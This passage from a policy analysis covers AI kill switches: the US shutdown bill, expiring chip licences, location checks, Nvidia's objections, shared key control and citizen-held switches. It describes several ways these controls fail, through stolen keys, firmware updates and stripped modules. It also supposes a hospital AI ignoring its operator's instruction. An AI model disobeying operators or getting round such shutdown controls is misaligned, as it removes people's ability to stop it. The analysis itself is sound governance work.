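Lieu and Moran's strongest argument is that the government already stops AI systems, but with laws meant for other purposes. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. A dedicated law would at least specify which official could give an order, on what grounds, and what right of appeal companies would have. The sponsors also argue that no law requires developers to be able to stop their systems, and that this matters more as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions.

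Some supporters of shutdown systems expect them to benefit the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares them to the brakes that let cars go fast, and says that developers with reliable controls will win customers. This is plausible for a bank that worries about an AI agent making unauthorised payments, but less so for a foreign ministry that worries about the US government, because the same switch would make the product less attractive to the ministry.

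Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Broad support for such a general idea is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether voters want DHS to control the switch. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

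Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill is fairly specific about who would use it, since it names the official and the agencies to consult. It is also reasonably clear about what DHS could order a covered company to do, though not about licensed copies. Their criticism is most convincing on justification, because the bill sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control. If a hospital's AI system ignored one instruction from its operator, that could count as disobedience in a "high-stakes context", even if nobody was hurt.

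Omitting a minimum level of harm is reasonable, because a government that had to wait for ten deaths would act too late. The proportionality requirement is meant to keep DHS from overreacting to small failures, but in an emergency DHS would judge proportionality itself, and the provider would have to obey before anyone reviewed the decision. A narrower first step, such as suspending one account for a day, would need much less justification than withdrawing a model from everyone.

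The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and attributes it to science fiction scenarios. That description was more persuasive before the attack on Hugging Face, which was real, though far less serious than an assault on air traffic control or the power grid. The Brown study also makes a case for planning without assuming anything close to the end of the world.

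### Other proposals and where they stand

Besides the House bill, Feldgoise and colleagues list three recent American proposals: Senate bill S. 5417, a bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Some of the proposals would require companies to have a switch, while others would also let officials order its use.

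Proposals in Congress also address how the government would learn about an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident. In an opinion article, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes another proposal that would require a report to a federal department within seven days and give the department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases. Even seven days is too slow for an emergency order, so DHS would have to hear about the incident from someone else or from a company that chose to report it immediately.

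In mid-November Feldgoise and colleagues still described the shutdown bills as proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Newsom's order doesn't depend on Congress. California can't shut down a server in Virginia, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, and a state rule that bound them could affect models their customers use anywhere.

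## Designs that build a switch into chips and machines

A shutdown order works only if it reaches someone able and willing to carry it out. To avoid relying on such a person, some researchers propose AI chips that stop automatically unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. A robot's controller could work the same way. Two members of the research group Epoch AI have raised the idea of giving such switches to ordinary citizens.

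### How an expiring authorisation works

AI chip researchers usually call this kind of expiring authorisation "offline licensing". *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for chips already on sale. The issuer signs licences with a private key that it never shares. Each chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.

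1. The chip's owner sends the issuer the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The issuer writes a small file containing that number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), and signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence is meant for it, and checks that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
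4. If everything matches, the chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

The issuer can stop the chip by withholding its next licence, so someone who seizes the chip gains nothing by cutting its network cable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that licences can arrive by any channel, so an honest owner doesn't need the cable either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chip could continue at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely, which would be much safer for a machine that a sudden halt would damage.

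Suppose a data centre has 9,000 chips on 90-day licences, 100 of which expire each day. The host state seizes the building and the issuer stops renewing the licences. The state loses the use of 3,000 chips within 30 days and all 9,000 within 90. On average, it gets another 45 days of work from each chip.

A mistaken refusal does exactly the same harm to an innocent owner. Shorter licences leave a seizer with less, but they also make mistakes more expensive:

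| Licence length | Work a seizer still gets, in days of the full cluster | Work an innocent owner loses during a ten-day mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 | 6% |
| 30 days | 15 | 17% |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 65% |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 95% |

Staggered renewals help an innocent owner, who can complain when the first 100 chips stop while the other 8,900 are still running. They also help a seizer who needs only a few chips. If a factory needs only ten, the seizer could move its work to the chips with the newest licences and keep it running for nearly 90 days.

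Owners may also save up licences. If every chip in the example had one unused 90-day licence in reserve, the seizer would get an average of 135 days of use instead of 45. Petrie suggests that the issuer demand proof that a chip has used its previous licence before granting another.

### Locks spread through the chip

The 2024 design depends on firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and Petrie accepts that someone with the right equipment could bypass it by attacking the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small lock circuits through each new chip. Each lock would control one minor but necessary job, such as addition or routing data, and block it without a recent licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand locks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the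 area of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

In this design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is powered on. Anyone who seized the chips and unplugged them to move them would need new licences before they worked again. Cutting a site's grid power does little if its generators take over, but even a brief loss of power inside the building would stop these chips until they received new licences. A data centre that lost power in a storm would also need new licences, possibly while its network connection was down. Petrie recommends licences that last at least several days, which wouldn't help a chip that has just restarted, and a plan for delivering them by satellite or by hand.

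Petrie mainly considers attacks by a private group that spends around $1 billion to unlock chips in secret. His harder case is a state that works openly on chips it has seized, which is also the case that matters most after an expropriation. Nobody has tested the design against such a state.

The keys are a weak point too. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, every chip that relied on it would stop permanently. Anyone who stole a copy could issue unlimited licences. Keeping more backups makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Petrie would use separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft or loss affects only some of them.

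### What exists so far

In 2024 Petrie thought that a robust firmware version might take six months to develop and could be running on existing chips within a year. He thought a hardware version would take two to four years. Nvidia's documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and he expected the work to be simpler than what Nvidia did in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its products.

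*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reported in May 2026 that neither licensing nor timed location checks existed on current hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that put on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there were no working prototypes. It also notes that the H100 already counts its operations, memory use and power consumption. Most of the metering therefore exists, but the mechanism to stop the chip from running does not. The main obstacle to a basic switch is probably that no government has required one and no manufacturer has wanted to sell one.

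Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Some lack the firmware needed to add a licence check later, and an evader could combine them with newer chips to get more computing power than a regulator knew about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers attaching a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, which officials would first have to find. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year.

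### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can only add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a different machine.

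*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that manufacturers could add such checks through a firmware update. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a CSET estimate, says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using the chip.

Location checks are nearly useless when a host state seizes a data centre, because the chips stay in place and continue to report a permitted address. The checks are much better at catching smugglers, but even then most schemes only produce a report that someone else must act on. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes an additional chip that would enforce the location limit itself.

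### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

In summer 2025 China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

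Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered about a week later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that any such mechanism existed and urged American policymakers not to require one, because it would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in access for the government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

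Car lenders already use a very similar switch, the starter interrupter, and the thousands of wrongful lockouts it has caused are good evidence for Reber's side. The Clipper Chip is a weaker comparison because it was designed to let the government read messages, whereas a licence check doesn't need to reveal anything about a chip's work. But the Clipper Chip and licence checks both depend on someone guarding a small set of extremely valuable keys, and Reber is right that this creates a single point of failure.

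Nvidia also had sales to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the statement in English and Chinese. So it was reassuring Beijing while it lobbied Washington. An American law requiring a switch would have made the Chinese regulator's accusation true of every new chip.

Fifteen months later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets US export officials check the identity and location of chips during audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence isn't a kill switch, but for these customers it is no longer the optional, user-controlled software that Reber had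 defended.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its decision on Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

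The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggled chips. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them, such as a location check or periodic on-site audits. Nothing in this requirement would disable a chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits needn't be unannounced, so an operator could hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. The bill would also have Commerce study stronger mechanisms, which on Rehman's reading might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes.

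In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed to join the defence package. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December.

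The MATCH Act would affect ASML more directly than any chip design would, because companies like ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The US government could then let those machines run down by refusing permission, without anyone installing a lock.

### Who holds the key

Control depends more on who issues the licences than on the engineering, and the technology leaves that choice open. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on the AI chip. It says that the power to set those rules could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

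| Who issues licences | Who can stop the chips | Could a host state that seized them keep them running? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The maker, or its home state by ordering it to refuse | Yes, if the maker sells it renewals |
| The maker's home state | The home state | Only with the home state's consent |
| The host state | The host state | Yes |
| The owner | The owner | Yes, if it can force the owner to sign |
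| Nine states, six of which must sign | Any four of the nine | Only if six agree |

Petrie thinks regulators should decide who gets licences and chip makers should deliver them, because makers might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. This would also address the risk that a maker might sell renewals to whoever seized the chips, but it would give the same power to a government. If the United States had issued licences for every Nvidia chip in June 2026, officials could have stopped foreign customers' own copies of a model as well as the hosted service.

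A host state that issues its own chip licences is safe from a foreign cut-off. Companies operating there are less safe, because the government can stop their chips without entering the building, or seize the chips and renew the licences itself. The switch would therefore not protect a foreign investor.

Sharing the key among several parties is the usual answer to these problems. If there are *n* holders and *k* must sign each licence, any *k* of them can keep the chips running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop them by refusing to sign. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as one option. Under that rule, six of nine holders would have to sign, and any four could block a licence.

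Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a given renewal, independently of the others. A single issuer would then stop the chips by mistake 5 per cent of the time. If all nine had to sign, mistakes would stop them 37 per cent of the time. Under the six-of-nine rule, this would happen about 0.06 per cent of the time. These figures make the shared key look safer than it is, because states belong to alliances and do not act independently. If four of the nine always vote with Washington, Washington has a kill switch, because the other five are one signature short of the six needed to keep the chips running.

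*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that joint control would make the world more stable. A state that is strong now but falling behind in AI might be tempted to use military force while it still can, and a lasting vote over how chips work would give it less reason to. A state able to make its own chips could leave the arrangement, but only gradually, so the others would have time to react. This argument is reasonable for states that buy all their chips, but less persuasive for a state with a chip industry, which can sign the agreement and start building the capacity to leave it.

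An update could also remove some or all of the parties that share the keys. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulators' public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could remove all of the regulators by releasing new firmware with a different key, and its home state could order it to. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by building the keys permanently into the circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that, in designs that allow updates, an update can change how the chip accepts later ones. Under a six-of-nine rule, six states could sign an update that excludes the other three.

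### Switches held by citizens

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) ask how a society could share its income if AI and robots did nearly all the work. They order the proposals by how much control each would give people over the machines themselves, rather than only over the money they earn.

The weakest arrangement relies on owners to give away some of their wealth every year. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the machines only by voting for politicians who regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens directly. The strongest arrangement also gives each citizen some equipment with a kill switch, a device that lets the owner direct, stop or even destroy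 the equipment.

Trammell and Ho admit that this last idea "might sound cartoonish", and warn that destruction devices in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. They include it because people could use a switch as workers once used strikes. Industrial employers and governments needed workers, and workers who lived close together and could read were able to organise and stop work until they got political rights. If robots do the work, strikes no longer threaten employers or governments, but a switch would let people withhold the machines instead.

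They also give the case against worrying. Rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour few employers want, and this support need not end. That is fair, but those payments exist in societies where most other adults still work and could strike, so they are limited evidence about a society where hardly anyone could.

Someone who received a basic income could in principle use it to buy a switch. Trammell and Ho's best reason for the state to hand out switches is that each one also protects the owner's neighbours, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership protected everyone from oppression. People tend to spend too little on things that mostly benefit others.

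Another design would give each person one share of the power to authorise automated machines. Every machine would contain a security module that needs a fresh authorisation at regular intervals to keep running. Each share would count in favour of authorisation by default, but its holder could revoke it at any time. A special body would count the shares and send the machines their next authorisation only if enough of them, say 75 per cent, remained in force. Separate organisations would pay out the machines' profits, so that no single one could cut off a person's income.

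In a country of 40 million adults, the machines would stop once just over 10 million had revoked. Revoking takes seconds, needs no picket line for the police to break up, and leaves no vacancies for strike-breakers to fill. But under this design it has no effect below the threshold, whereas a strike by a tenth of workers cuts output by roughly a tenth. Individually owned machines would work more like a strike, since each owner would stop only their own.

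Citizens' threat to switch off the machines is also less credible than it looks, because they would depend on those machines for food and for the dividends that pay for it. A ruler with six months of supplies could outlast a family with a week's worth. Exempting farms, hospitals and waterworks from the shutdown would let citizens hold out, but it would also give the ruler a strong reason to have as many other facilities as possible classed as exempt.

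### How the citizens' switch could fail

Under the 75 per cent threshold, any group with more than a quarter of the shares could stop the machines the economy depends on. It could demand money or a change in the law for leaving its authorisation in force, and as many as three groups could hold such a veto at once. Hart and Moore's objection to multiple vetoes applies here, since investors would expect to pay off each group. Requiring a majority to revoke would prevent most of this, but a persecuted minority of 30 per cent could then no longer stop the machines. A minority of 10 per cent can't stop them under either rule.

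People can't sell their share under this design, but it would be hard to stop them from selling a promise not to revoke. Suppose 16 million of the 40 million adults want to stop the machines, and the government has to persuade about 6 million of them not to revoke. Paying them $500 each would cost $3 billion, which is little compared with the value of controlling a whole economy. Threats may cost even less if the government can see who has revoked.

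Secrecy would discourage bribery, as it does in elections, because people are less willing to pay for a promise they can't check. But secret revocations are harder to count honestly, because if people can prove that the system recorded their revocation, they can also be forced to prove that they never made one.

The body that counts revocations is the next target, because the people inside it can decide whether the machines run. A ruler who controls it can keep the machines authorised after half the country has revoked, and a rebel group or foreign intelligence service that controls it can stop them when nobody has. Splitting the counting among several bodies under a two-thirds rule would make capture harder, at least if a single government doesn't appoint them all.

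Preventing removal of the hardware seems to be the hardest problem to solve. A government that holds the machines can spend years paying engineers to strip out the modules or build new machines without them. It only needs to convert enough machines to supply the army and the police. If 5 per cent is enough, then once those machines are free of the switch, using it would cut off the rest of the population without restraining the people it was meant to restrain.

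Citizens could revoke the machines' authorization as soon as inspectors find one with its switch removed, while the switch still works on the rest. That requires honest inspectors. It also requires millions of people to shut down their own economy over a few hundred machines, because a careful government would never remove the switch from more than that at a time.

### Whether a switch is worth having

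A simple test compares what a switch saves in an average year with what it costs. It is worth having if:

chance of need × success rate × loss averted > chance of false or hostile use × cost of that use

The figures below are invented to show how the test works. The first column is for expiring licences at one large data centre, and the second is for a national switch held by citizens. The chances are for one year, and the success rate includes cases where the switch deters without anyone having to use it.

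| | Data centre | Citizens' switch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of need | 1% | 0.2% |
| Success rate | 50% | 20% |
| Loss averted | $10 billion | 10 years of national output |
| **Average yearly benefit** | $50 million | 0.4% of a year's output |
| Yearly chance of false or hostile use | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of that use | $1 billion | 5% of a year's output |
| **Average yearly cost** | $20 million | 0.25% of a year's output |

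Both switches pass. The data centre's licences would no longer pass if the chance of false or hostile use rose above 5 per cent a year, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the issuer's records and the security of its keys. The citizens' switch would fail if its success rate fell below one in eight, and a government could push the rate well below that by secretly removing the switch from the machines that supply its army.

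Mistakes happen often enough that an issuer could estimate their frequency from a few years of records. The chance that a government will turn on its citizens is close to a guess, as is the value of preventing it, yet the result depends heavily on both of these inputs. Supporters of a switch can therefore nearly always get a favorable result by assuming a large enough disaster.

Scale also makes mistakes more harmful. An issuer that licensed every data centre in a country could stop them all at once, much as an attack disabled many of Viasat's modems and a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. Customers would then have no other data centre in the country to use.

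The test also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose the data centre's owner bears the whole $20 million cost but receives only $10 million of the $50 million benefit, because most of the benefit goes to a home state that wants to keep chips away from its rivals. The owner is $10 million a year worse off with the switch and will buy other chips if it can, even though the switch is worth having overall. The home state could pay the difference. Petrie suggests that the government instead let companies sell locked chips to customers that export controls would otherwise rule out, which would cost it less.
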